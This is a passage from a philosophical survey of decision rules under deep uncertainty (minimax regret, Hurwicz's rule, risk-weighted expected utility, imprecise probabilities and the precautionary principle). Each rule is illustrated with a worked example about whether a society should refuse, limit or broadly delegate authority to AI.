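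Anderson and Zachary describe a case where minimax regret works better than maximin. If one scenario is terrible whatever you do, maximin chooses the option that is least bad in that scenario, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose the chooser might also come to hold a valuation D, under which life is bad however society makes its decisions. Under D, refusing scores −10, limited delegation −9 and broad delegation −8. Each option's worst outcome is now under D, so maximin switches from refusing to broad delegation over a two-point difference. The regrets under D are only 2, 1 and 0, so minimax regret still picks limited delegation.

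They also compared the two rules on random problems of the same size as the running example, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. They drew each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Someone who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so minimax regret does almost as well here. But a chooser who doesn't know p can't assume that the scenarios are equally likely.

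The main weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. If refusing were not an option, the best available score under B would be 30 instead of 40, and limited and broad delegation would tie, each with a largest regret of 30. Suppose instead that refusing stays available and a fourth option is added, a permanent handover to AI that scores 130 under G and −20 under B. The largest regrets become 90 for refusing, 60 for limited delegation, 40 for broad delegation and 60 for the handover, so the rule now picks broad delegation instead of limited delegation.

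Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this. Gulko and Leung (2018) point out in *Maximin Safety* that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state leaves all the regrets unchanged. A new proposal can change the result only if it is the best available under at least one valuation. In a debate about AI, someone who wanted broad delegation could influence the result by promoting a more extreme plan with very large benefits.

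Anderson and Zachary assume that the decision does not affect the scenarios, although they note that some decisions are self-reinforcing. Transformative choices can violate this assumption. The 60 points of regret for refusing apply to someone who refuses and comes to hold G anyway. If people come to hold G only by living with delegation, nobody who refuses will feel that regret. The largest regret for refusing would then be 0, so minimax regret would recommend it. The case for limited delegation therefore depends on how people come to hold each valuation, even though minimax regret was supposed to work without that information.

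### Hurwicz's rule

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951 that considers both the worst and the best outcome. According to *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), he meant it for situations in which the evidence is too sparse for probabilities. The chooser picks a number a between 0 and 1 that says how much weight to give the worst outcome:

$$H(A)=a\,\min_i u_i(A)+(1-a)\,\max_i u_i(A)$$

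Some writers attach the weight to the best outcome instead. Frick and Iijima attach it to the worst, as here, in a later version of the rule that uses expected utilities. A weight of 1 gives maximin, and a weight of 0 considers only the best case. The options are worth:

- refusing: 40
- limited delegation: 30a + 70(1 − a) = 70 − 40a
- broad delegation: 100(1 − a)

Broad delegation is best when a is below 0.5, limited delegation when a is between 0.5 and 0.75, and refusing when a is above 0.75. The two adjacent options tie at each boundary.

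These are the thresholds for expected value with a in place of 1 − p, the credence in B. The formulas match because both kinds of delegation have their worst outcome under B and their best under G. The chooser no longer has to estimate how likely B is, but still has to choose a value for a. Evidence could in principle settle p, but a is a measure of how pessimistic the chooser wants to be, so two people with the same evidence could use different values of a.

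With more than two valuations, the rule considers only an option's highest and lowest scores. An option that scores 100 under nine valuations and 0 under a tenth therefore ranks equally with one that scores 0 under nine and 100 under the tenth. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes other rules with the same limitation, in which the weights change with the size of the best and worst outcomes or the gap between them. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow developed a general account of such rules.

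### Caution when the credences are exact

When these rules are cautious, it is because the chooser has no probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can reasonably be cautious even when they know the probabilities. Her *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) gives the example of someone choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer has a utility of 1 and is 99% likely, success as a musician has a utility of 10 and is 10% likely, and failure at either has a utility of 0. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99, but Buchak thinks that someone with only one life to live may reasonably prefer the safer career.

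Her theory starts from another way of calculating expected utility. Think of limited delegation at p = 0.6 as a guaranteed 30 points plus a 60% chance of 40 more. Its expected utility is 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 54, the same as before. Buchak lets the chooser replace the 0.6 with a different weight, given by a *risk function* r. For an option with n possible values, ordered from worst to best, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

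$$REU(A)=u_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n}r(P_k)\,(u_k-u_{k-1})$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of getting at least $u_k$. The function r never decreases as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak illustrates caution with r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that might not happen. At p = 0.6 that weight is 0.36, and the options are worth:

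- refusing: 40
- limited delegation: 30 + 0.36 × 40 = 44.4
- broad delegation: 0 + 0.36 × 100 = 36

Broad delegation has the highest expected value at p = 0.6, but when the chooser weights risk in this way, it ranks last and limited delegation ranks first.

| Credence in G (p) | Refusing | Limited delegation | Broad delegation | Best with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 36.4 | 16 | Refusing |
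| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 25 | Refusing and limited tie |
| 0.6 | 40 | 44.4 | 36 | Limited |
| 0.7 | 40 | 49.6 | 49 | Limited |
| 0.8 | 40 | 55.6 | 64 | Broad |

Limited delegation now beats refusing only when p is above 0.5, compared with 0.25 under expected value. Broad delegation needs p above about 0.71, compared with 0.5 under expected value. A more cautious function raises the thresholds again. With r(p) = p³, refusing is best at p = 0.6, because limited delegation is worth only 38.6. As Weithman notes, maximin is the extreme case, in which r is 0 for every probability below 1.

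A defender of expected utility could reply that the utilities should already reflect any reasonable caution. If losing control is so terrible, the 0 in the table should be lower. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, accepts that some caution comes from a person's utilities. Someone might dislike a gamble on money because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. But she thinks a person may also care more about how things go if they turn out badly. Two people could agree on p and on all six scores in the table and still disagree about how much potential gain to give up for a better worst case. Buchak thinks a wide range of these attitudes is reasonable, but not all of them. Someone with a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician would be overcautious to choose law.

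In her climate paper, she points out that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice happens only once. Offered either $4 for certain or a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing, people may disagree about a single round. Over a long series, almost everyone would take the flips, because they are nearly certain to average close to $5. A hospital network that tries AI scheduling in one department at a time, and can stop each trial, is roughly in the position of someone taking many flips. A society that adopts broad delegation gets only one, because it can't easily take its authority back and try again.

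Buchak also argues that we should be especially cautious on behalf of other people. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume that they would give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. She concludes that governments should make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of climate disaster for future people, even if that risk is fairly small. The same principle would favour caution about broad delegation, since many of the people who live with it will have had no say. Delegation may also change their attitudes to risk, so we might not learn much about those from today's attitudes. Other philosophers dispute whether respect for people's attitudes to risk supports caution on behalf of future generations.

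### Is it the risk or the ignorance?

A cautious person may be averse to *ambiguity*, which means disliking unknown probabilities and deciding as though they were unfavourable. A cautious person may also be averse to risk in Buchak's sense, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes whose probabilities are known. A person may have either attitude or both.

Complete aversion to ambiguity can lead to maximin. Under a rule called gamma-maximin, the chooser judges each option by its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions. Anderson and Zachary show that this is the same as ordinary maximin when the set includes every possible distribution.

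In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk aversion is the better basis for Rawls's concern with the worst-off and for the precautionary principle. Part of her argument, which Weithman quotes and reconstructs, concerns the veil of ignorance. Rawls doesn't let people behind the veil know how many people would belong to each social class, so they have no probabilities for where they will end up. Buchak asks what would follow if we discovered a law of human behaviour showing that a certain kind of society always has 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two.

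If the case for protecting the worst-off rests on ignorance, learning the class sizes would undermine it. But the belief that the worst-off have a special claim on us presumably doesn't depend on lacking those statistics. Buchak says that knowing the sizes would not bias anyone towards their own interests, so there is no need to hide them. If the sizes don't matter morally, the decision rule should ignore them. A chooser with an extreme risk function ignores them, because only the worst outcome counts, however unlikely it is. A less extreme function still gives the worst-off extra weight but also gives some weight to everyone else.

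The same test applies to caution about AI. Suppose an opponent of broad delegation objects that nobody knows what people would come to value, and then excellent evidence arrives that p is 0.6. If ignorance was the only problem, the opponent should now use expected value and support broad delegation. If the opponent still prefers limited delegation, the reason is more likely concern about how bad the outcome under B would be than dislike of unknown probabilities.

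Weithman rejects Buchak's argument as applied to Rawls's problem. He doubts that anyone could predict class sizes in enough detail, because they depend on people's preferences, the labour market and the level of technology. He also argues that fundamental principles of justice should not depend on such changeable facts. The first objection applies here too, because Buchak's formula can't be used without a value for the probability p. The second has less force here, since a decision about delegation is a policy for a particular society and should reflect the facts about it.

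Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls ambiguity aversion a seemingly reasonable attitude and argues that people who had it behind the veil would support a version of egalitarianism. Even a chooser concerned mainly with risk has to deal with ambiguity if they know only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. If they use r(p) = p², refusing is best when p is below 0.5 and limited delegation is best when p is above it. Broad delegation is never best in that range, so risk aversion is enough to rule it out but not to choose between the other two options.

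## What follows if your credences and values are imprecise?

A chooser who knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7 could pick a number from that range and use expected value. Some decision theorists prefer to keep the whole range and change the decision rule. They also let a chooser have a range of utilities for an outcome without a credence in each one. John Collins suggests that such a theory might suit transformative choice, because it could explain why a reasonable person might prefer a familiar option.

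### Neophobia

Pettigrew's fine-graining reply represents ignorance about an experience as credences about how much it is worth, then uses them to average its possible values. Suppose a familiar dish is worth 50 to you, and a new dish could be worth anything from 0 to 100. If you spread your credence evenly over that range, the new dish also has an expected utility of 50. You should then be indifferent between the two, and should order the new dish if it comes with a free drink worth one point. But you might still order the familiar dish because you dislike the unknown. Collins calls this *neophobia* and thinks decision theory should leave room for a rational version of it.

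A defender of fine-graining could lower the utilities of the new dish to reflect the discomfort of eating something strange. But a neophobe may expect no discomfort and just dislike choosing without knowing what the dish is worth to them. Buchak's risk function doesn't capture this either. It would favour the familiar dish, but it would treat the new dish like a lottery over familiar dishes with the same spread of values, whereas a neophobe might accept the lottery and still avoid the new dish.

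People often show a similar preference when the unknown quantity is a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the best-known case, Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn from the urn is red than that it is blue. They would also rather bet that it is blue or yellow than that it is red or yellow.

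No single probability fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. But the choices make sense for someone who lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3 and compares the lowest chance of winning each bet. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on blue has a chance of at least 0. A bet on blue or yellow has a 2/3 chance, while a bet on red or yellow has a chance of at least 1/3.

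This evidence is disputed. Some experiments find the pattern less often than the textbooks suggest, and the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it comes from a rule of thumb that makes sense in ordinary life, which is to be suspicious when someone offers you a bet with unknown odds, because they may know more than you do. This could also explain some dislike of new technology, since sellers usually know more about it than buyers.

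Collins looks for a model of neophobia in the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi, who allows a person's utilities to be indeterminate. Levi mostly applied the idea to conflicts of value, where someone has not settled how much one good matters compared with another. Collins proposes treating the unknown value of a new experience similarly. In the restaurant, you would have many utility functions, some ranking the new dish above the familiar one and some below it, and no credences to average them with.

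Levi distinguishes credences that are hard to discover by introspection from credences that are really indeterminate, and the same distinction matters for values. If there is already a fact about how much you would value the new dish, you can have a credence about it, as Pettigrew proposes, but if your values don't settle the matter, there is no such fact to have a credence about. The running example may involve both problems. Which valuation you will come to hold is an unknown fact about the future, and your values may not settle whether ten points under G matter as much as ten points under B.

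### Sets of probabilities and utilities

Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* describes a graduate considering medical school who cannot say exactly how attractive life as a physician would be. Thinking harder won't help, because her utilities are imprecise for lack of experience and may stay so until she has some. Paul's view of parenthood is similar, but Paul concludes that the chooser has no utility to use, whereas Weirich thinks a range of numbers may represent the graduate's attitude accurately when no single number does.

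Weirich's model covers only half of the problem of transformative choice. He assumes that adopting an option does not change the utilities of its outcomes, but a personally transformative choice does change them. The running example avoids this difficulty by treating the valuations as states the chooser might end up in. The chooser can then be unsure about both the likelihood of each state and the scores in the table.

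A set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents imprecise credences, and a set of utility functions can represent imprecise values. Philosophers often compare the set of probability functions to a committee whose members each have exact credences and together represent one person's state of belief. When the person learns something, every member updates on it in the usual way.

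A person with imprecise attitudes may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Slightly improving one option would end indifference, but it may not settle this kind of indecision. For example, if p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, limited delegation is better than broad delegation at the bottom of the range and worse at the top, even if both of limited delegation's scores rise by one point. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that when evidence is poor, people *ought* to lack some preferences, because a complete ranking would commit them to credences that their evidence doesn't support.

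### Three rules

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the chooser's set of probabilities and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of utility functions. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in $\mathcal{P}$ and one utility function in $\mathcal{U}$. In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley credits this rule to Levi. E-admissibility may permit several options, and it doesn't rank them.

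Gamma-maximin always ranks the options. With one utility function, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} EU_p(A)$$

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes the rule as a game in which nature picks the probability in the set $\mathcal{P}$ that is worst for you. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single probability, the rule is the same as maximizing expected value.

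The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that depends on where the chooser starts. Under his *inertia rule*, you leave the status quo Q for another option A only if

$$EU_p(A) > EU_p(Q)\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal{P}$$

Suppose first that p can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and that the scores in the table are exact. Limited delegation is then worth between 42 and 58, and broad delegation between 30 and 70. Both are E-admissible, because limited delegation is best when p is just below 0.5 and broad delegation is best when p is above it. Refusing is best only when p is below 0.25, so it is not E-admissible. The lowest values are 40 for refusing, 42 for limited delegation and 30 for broad delegation, so gamma-maximin selects limited delegation. A chooser who starts from refusal and follows the inertia rule also moves to limited delegation, since it is worth more than 40 throughout the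 range. They stop there, because broad delegation is worse than limited delegation when p is below 0.5.

Now lower the bottom of the range to 0.2.

| | p from 0.3 to 0.7 | p from 0.2 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing | 40 | 40 |
| Value of limited delegation | 42 to 58 | 38 to 58 |
| Value of broad delegation | 30 to 70 | 20 to 70 |
| E-admissible | Limited and broad | All three |
| Gamma-maximin | Limited | Refusing |
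| Inertia rule, starting from refusal | Move to limited | Stay |

All three verdicts change, although the chooser has become only slightly less sure about p. Both kinds of delegation do worst when p is lowest, so gamma-maximin recommends whatever expected value would recommend at the bottom of the range. The top of the range makes no difference, so the rule would still recommend refusing if the range ran from 0.2 to 0.99.

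Expected value also has a threshold, since its recommendation changes when p crosses 0.25. But with imprecise credences the recommendation can depend entirely on the lower end of the range, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that this is 0.3 instead of 0.2. A chooser who wouldn't commit to one exact probability now has to specify two, one for each end of the range. Getting the lower end wrong can also lead to a large loss. With the wider range, refusing improves the lowest expected value by only 2 points, but gives up 18 points if p turns out to be 0.7.

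Imprecise utilities can have the same effect. If the probability range is again 0.3 to 0.7, but limited delegation might score as little as 27 under B instead of 30, its lowest expected value is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 27 = 39.9. Gamma-maximin, applied to the utilities as well as the probabilities, again recommends refusing.

Gamma-maximin also yields a neophobic verdict when the credences are exact. Suppose p is 0.6, but the score of broad delegation under B could be anything from −60 to 0, because nobody has lived under it. The expected value of broad delegation is then between 36 and 60, compared with exactly 54 for limited delegation. Gamma-maximin picks limited delegation, however good the reasons for thinking that p is 0.6. E-admissibility permits either, which is arguably closer to what Collins wants, since it allows people to avoid the unknown without requiring them to.

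### Why use the lowest expected value?

One argument for gamma-maximin comes from Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, explain it using a panel of experts who have different probabilities but the same utilities. If all the experts agree that one policy is at least as good as another, the decision-maker should agree too. Unless all the experts agree that an uncertain policy is at least as good as a given certain outcome, the decision-maker should prefer the certain outcome. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a decision-maker whose ranking is complete and satisfies both conditions must use gamma-maximin.

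The case for refusal depends mostly on the second condition. With p between 0.2 and 0.7, some experts think limited delegation is worth less than 40, so the condition requires the chooser to prefer a certain 40. Someone who doesn't already favour caution has little reason to accept this condition. It favours refusal here only because refusing has the same score in both columns of the table.

Gamma-maximin can even pick an option that no expert considers best. Troffaes gives an example with six options and a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

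| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Third | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Gamma-maximin picks the third option, which guarantees 2.35. But the first option is better when the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the second is better when it is above 35%. At least one of them therefore beats the third option whatever the chance of heads, so the third option is not E-admissible. This can't happen with the running example's original three options, because no two of them do worst at opposite ends of the range.

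The statistician Peter Walley favoured a rule that Troffaes calls *maximality*, which is more permissive than E-admissibility. It rules out an option only if a single alternative is better on every probability in the range. Maximality permits the guaranteed 2.35 because neither of the other two options beats it throughout the range.

Like Anderson and Zachary, Troffaes assumes that the choice doesn't affect the probabilities. Suppose people already live under limited delegation and p is between 0.55 and 0.7. If p is the same for both kinds of delegation, broad delegation is better throughout the range, and the inertia rule recommends adopting it. But if the chance of coming to hold G can differ between them, limited delegation might be worth as much as 58 and broad delegation as little as 55, so the inertia rule recommends keeping limited delegation.

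### Does E-admissibility permit too much?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that E-admissibility gives each probability in the set too much influence, because it permits an option that is best on one probability even if it is poor on almost all the others. They discuss a climate study that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two. E-admissibility would probably have permitted all three, because each is best on some probability that fits the evidence. In the running example, it also permits all three options once the range reaches down to 0.2, so it doesn't help a government choose among them.

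Levi's supporters could reply that a rule shouldn't give more guidance than the evidence supports, since it can't remove the chooser's ignorance. A chooser can also add a second step, such as a precautionary test that applies only to E-admissible options. But without some further rule, a series of permissible choices can leave the chooser worse off. Suppose an improved version of limited delegation scores 71 under G and 31 under B. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, someone who has it may switch to broad delegation, and then to the original version of limited delegation. Each switch is permissible, but the chooser ends up one point worse off under both valuations. The inertia rule would block the first switch, but it would also make the choice depend on where the chooser starts.

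Mogensen and Thorstad think gamma-maximin has a related fault, because it uses only the most pessimistic probability. They suggest drawing on voting theory instead, treating each probability in the set as a member of a committee and asking which voting method the committee should use.

One method counts the probabilities on which each option is best, like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate. Another resembles approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. It counts the probabilities on which an option's expected value reaches a fixed minimum. With p between 0.2 and 0.7, equal weight throughout the range and a minimum of 45, the results are:

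| Option | Share of the range where it is best | Share where it is worth at least 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 10% | 0% |
| Limited delegation | 50% | 65% |
| Broad delegation | 40% | 50% |

Limited delegation wins both votes. It still wins under approval voting if the range starts at 0.3, so approval voting avoids the reversal that gamma-maximin produced.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer approval voting because the first method can split the vote. Suppose we add a second version of limited delegation that scores 72 under G and 29 under B. The two versions are now best on about 35% and 17% of the range, so broad delegation wins with 38%, even though its scores haven't changed. Approval voting with a fixed minimum avoids this problem because a new option can't affect how many votes the others receive.

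Choosing the minimum still takes judgment. With a minimum of 40, refusing is the best option because it always reaches 40. With a minimum of 55, broad delegation is best because it reaches 55 in 30% of the range, compared with 15% for limited delegation. Mogensen and Thorstad favour a fixed minimum partly because avoiding catastrophe is important in long-term policy, and an outcome can be catastrophic even when nothing better was available. But they leave alternative values out of their discussion. Someone unsure whether to judge by G or by B may also be unsure which minimum to set.

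A deeper objection is that counting shares of a range looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. If you think p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, your credence in G should be the average, 0.45, and you can use expected value again. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights need not be probabilities if no member of the set is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and it is harder to defend when p stands for an unknown fact, such as the proportion of people who would come to hold G.

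Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, try to measure how E-admissible an option is instead of sorting options into permitted and forbidden. Any such measure makes the rule more decisive, but the chooser has to justify the measure.

### Paying not to know

The other main objection is that imprecise choosers can be inconsistent over time. Suppose a bill has a chance of between 0.3 and 0.7 of passing. You may take a certain 45 or a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin "matches" the bill, meaning that the coin lands heads and the bill passes, or the coin lands tails and the bill fails. If q is the chance that the bill passes, the chance of winning is

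$$0.5q+0.5(1-q)=0.5$$

The answer is 0.5 whatever q is. The bet is therefore worth exactly 50, and gamma-maximin prefers it to 45.

Now suppose you can see the coin before choosing. If it lands heads, you win only if the bill passes, and if it lands tails, you win only if the bill fails. Each of these might have a chance as low as 0.3, so however the coin lands, the lowest value of the bet falls to 30 and gamma-maximin requires you to take the 45. If you know this in advance, you would pay any amount below 5 not to see the coin. That seems irrational, because the information is free and you could always ignore it.

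Philosophers call it *dilation* when learning something widens a range of credences in this way. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that something like dilation is rational on a much broader class of theories, so it is not a special defect of imprecise credences. The widening looks reasonable here. Before the toss, the fairness of the coin guaranteed a chance of 0.5. Afterwards, the bet is just on the bill, which you know little about. This justifies the change in belief, but it doesn't justify paying to avoid that change.

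The payment depends on the decision rule. A chooser who has already taken the bet and follows the inertia rule will keep it after seeing the coin, since the bet might still be worth 70. They therefore have no reason to avoid looking. A chooser who uses E-admissibility may keep the bet or take the 45.

### Making gamma-maximin consistent

In a climate policy example from Bastianello and colleagues, scientists know that the chance of the climate having low sensitivity to carbon dioxide is 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 divides between medium and high. Policy f yields 10 if sensitivity is low or high, and policy g yields 10 if it is medium or high. The chance of a payoff is at least 1/3 for f and exactly 2/3 for g, so g is the better policy under gamma-maximin.

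The scientists then find out whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies yield 10. If it isn't, the chance that sensitivity is low is between 1/3 and 1. Policy f still has at least a 1/3 chance of yielding 10, but g might have none, so a decision-maker following gamma-maximin now prefers f. They chose g knowing that they would later either prefer f or be indifferent.

The repair is to enlarge the set of probabilities at the start. List the things you might learn, $E_1$ to $E_n$. Take one expert's probabilities for which of them you will learn. For each $E_i$, take the updated probabilities of any expert, who may be a different one each time. Then combine them:

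$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_0(E_i)\,P_i(\,\cdot\mid E_i)$$

Here $P_0$ is the first expert's probability function and $P_i(\,\cdot\mid E_i)$ is the updated one for $E_i$. The enlarged set contains every $Q$ you can build this way. Economists call such a set *rectangular*. Epstein and Schneider had already shown that gamma-maximin is consistent over time exactly when the set is rectangular.

Bastianello and colleagues prove that the rectangular panel is the largest new panel that meets three conditions. The new panel must include all the original experts, keep the original rankings of bets on what you will learn, and keep the rankings the original panel would have after learning it. With the rectangular panel, Gamma-maximin gives consistent choices.

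In the coin example, the enlarged set allows one value of q if the coin lands heads and a different one if it lands tails. The chance of winning could then be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the bet is worth 30 from the start. You take the 45 and have no reason to avoid seeing the coin. But you become consistent only by treating a bet with a known 50% chance of winning as if the chance might be just 30%.

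The effect can be worse than that. Bastianello and colleagues compare g with a policy that pays 10 only if sensitivity is low. The original experts all agree that g has a 2/3 chance of paying and the other policy a 1/3 chance. After the enlargement, the lowest chance of paying is 0 for g and 1/9 for the other policy, so gamma-maximin ranks the other policy above g, even though every original expert thought it half as likely to pay. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as the effect of greater ambiguity. But Ghirardato and colleagues, whom they quote, think consistency over time is a compelling requirement only when ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison.

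The repair is also hard to apply to transformative choice. It requires that the chooser know beforehand what they might learn and that all the experts share one unchanging utility function. It removes reversals caused by new information, but a person who comes to hold B may reverse their judgment without having learned anything new about the world.

### Judging whole plans

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks inconsistency over time is a reason to have precise credences, because people with imprecise ones can turn down a series of offers that would together bring a certain gain. Suppose p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a government considers two proposals in turn. Expanding AI scheduling would gain 15 points under G and lose 10 under B. A scheme that keeps human managers trained would lose 10 under G and gain 15 under B. Considered alone, each has an expected value between −2.5 and 7.5, so the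 inertia rule rejects both, even though together they would have gained 5 points under either valuation.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga's argument does not establish its conclusion. One defence is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. Adopting both proposals beats adopting neither on every probability, so a government that considered them together would accept both, even under the inertia rule. This works only if the government knows the second proposal is coming when it decides on the first, and it may not.

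Lennertz (2022) discusses another defence, from Sarah Moss. She thinks that a person with imprecise credences can identify with one of the precise credences in their set and act on it, much as someone in a moral dilemma can commit to one side without denying that the other has a claim on them. Suppose that in the coin case you identify with a credence of 0.6 that the bill passes. The bet is then worth 60 if you see heads, so you take it, and 40 if you see tails, so you take the 45 instead. Looking is worth 52.5 on average and betting without looking is worth 50, so you would no longer pay to avoid looking.

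Lennertz objects that if a rule requires people always to act on the same precise credence from their set, it is unclear why that credence isn't simply their real one, in which case their credences are no longer imprecise. Moss's view lets people change their minds about which credence to identify with, even when they have learned nothing new. This keeps their credences imprecise but allows some of the inconsistency again.

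How much this matters depends on whether the chooser can undo the earlier choice. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, one government might identify with 0.45 and adopt limited delegation, and the next might identify with 0.6 and adopt broad delegation. A third that identified with 0.45 again would prefer limited delegation but might by then be unable to get its authority back.

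## Can the precautionary principle be made into a consistent rule?

A government that might be unable to take its authority back could adopt a simpler policy of avoiding anything that might end in catastrophe, even if nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. This idea underlies the precautionary principle, which has appeared in treaties on health and the environment since the 1980s. The official wording is loose. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't specify what a state should do. Philosophers who have tried to write an exact rule disagree about whether any version is consistent with our other beliefs about rational choice.

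### Choosing, judging evidence and the burden of proof

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes versions of the principle that tell people what to do from versions about what to believe or how to reach a decision. The philosopher Martin Peterson, the best-known critic of precaution as a rule for choosing, accepts it as a rule about what to believe.

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, says that people assessing risks should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, because wrongly believing that a substance is hazardous is seldom disastrous. His example is a drug trial in London in March 2006, in which six healthy volunteers received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and became critically ill. He thinks it would have made sense to expect a dangerous reaction, and therefore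 not to give everyone the drug at once.

In the running example, suppose the evidence supports a credence p of 0.6 in G. Assessors who prefer false alarms might use 0.45 instead. The chooser still maximises expected value, but the best option changes from broad to limited delegation. This assumes that the assessors know which mistake is worse, and someone who comes to hold G will think it was the false alarm.

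Another version of the principle places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on this version in the 1998 Wingspread statement. Supporters usually want evidence up to some threshold, not certainty. Peterson objects that anyone who makes a claim should support it, whatever the claim is. Many people already believe that genetically modified food is safe, and he doesn't see why they should change their minds without a reason. Demanding proof beforehand could also amount to a ban on broad delegation, because the best evidence about how people would value it would come from people who had lived with it.

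### Peterson's charge of incoherence

Peterson argued against precaution as a rule of choice in a 2006 article, *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Because supporters don't agree on a wording, he looked for conditions weak enough that every supporter should accept them. One condition requires you to prefer whichever of two options is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and to be indifferent if they are equally likely to. A weaker condition requires that preference only when the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one option is *sufficiently* more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe.

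He proved that even the weaker condition is inconsistent with three other principles taken together:

- *Dominance*: if one option is at least as good as another in every state and better in some state, you should prefer it.
- *Total order*: you can rank any two options, and your rankings are transitive, so if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- *The Archimedean condition*: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

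*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten from −10 to −5 improves it by the same amount, so the gamble with both changes is as good as the original.

Peterson regards these principles as fundamental, so he gives up precaution instead. He adds that if supporters avoid his proof by keeping the precautionary principle vague, it has no implications for what anyone should do. Calling the principle "incoherent" is a little strong because, as Boyer-Kassem points out, Peterson shows that it conflicts with other principles, not that it contradicts itself.

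### What Boyer-Kassem thinks the proofs leave out

Boyer-Kassem argues that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases for which people want a precautionary principle. Peterson's proofs require a complete list of possible outcomes, but many supporters of the principle have in mind cases where nobody has one. For example, before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, no list of their effects would have included this damage.

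He also thinks the Archimedean condition begs the question. Supporters of precaution think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, and the condition assumes the opposite. It also assumes that people can compare very different outcomes, such as economic gains in one place and deaths in another.

If he is right, Peterson's result has little bearing on transformative choice. A society considering broad delegation may be unable to say how likely its people are to come to hold B, or whether ten points under G matter as much as ten points under B.

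Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's weaker condition compares only the most likely catastrophic result of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. Suppose the first would kill the repair team in one situation, which has a 20% chance, and the second would kill them in any of four others, each with a chance of about 10%. The first repair is safer, because it has a 20% chance of killing the team and the second has a chance of about 40%. But Peterson's condition compares 20% with 10% and recommends the second repair. If you describe the four situations as one, it recommends the first.

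### Stewart's two theorems

Peterson suggested that his proofs could extend to values that people can't compare, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it. Stewart (2025) extends them to such values in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, using far weaker assumptions than Peterson's.

Stewart assumes only that the chooser has a *choice function*, which takes any set of options and returns one or more acceptable ones. The chooser doesn't have to be able to rank the options or say which of two events is more likely. Precaution then applies only where the chooser can compare the likelihoods of the events.

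The first theorem concerns a version of Peterson's stronger condition. When there are only two options, the one more likely to lead to catastrophe is unacceptable, and if catastrophe is equally likely under both, both are acceptable. Stewart proves that this condition is inconsistent with *covariance*, the idea that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely.

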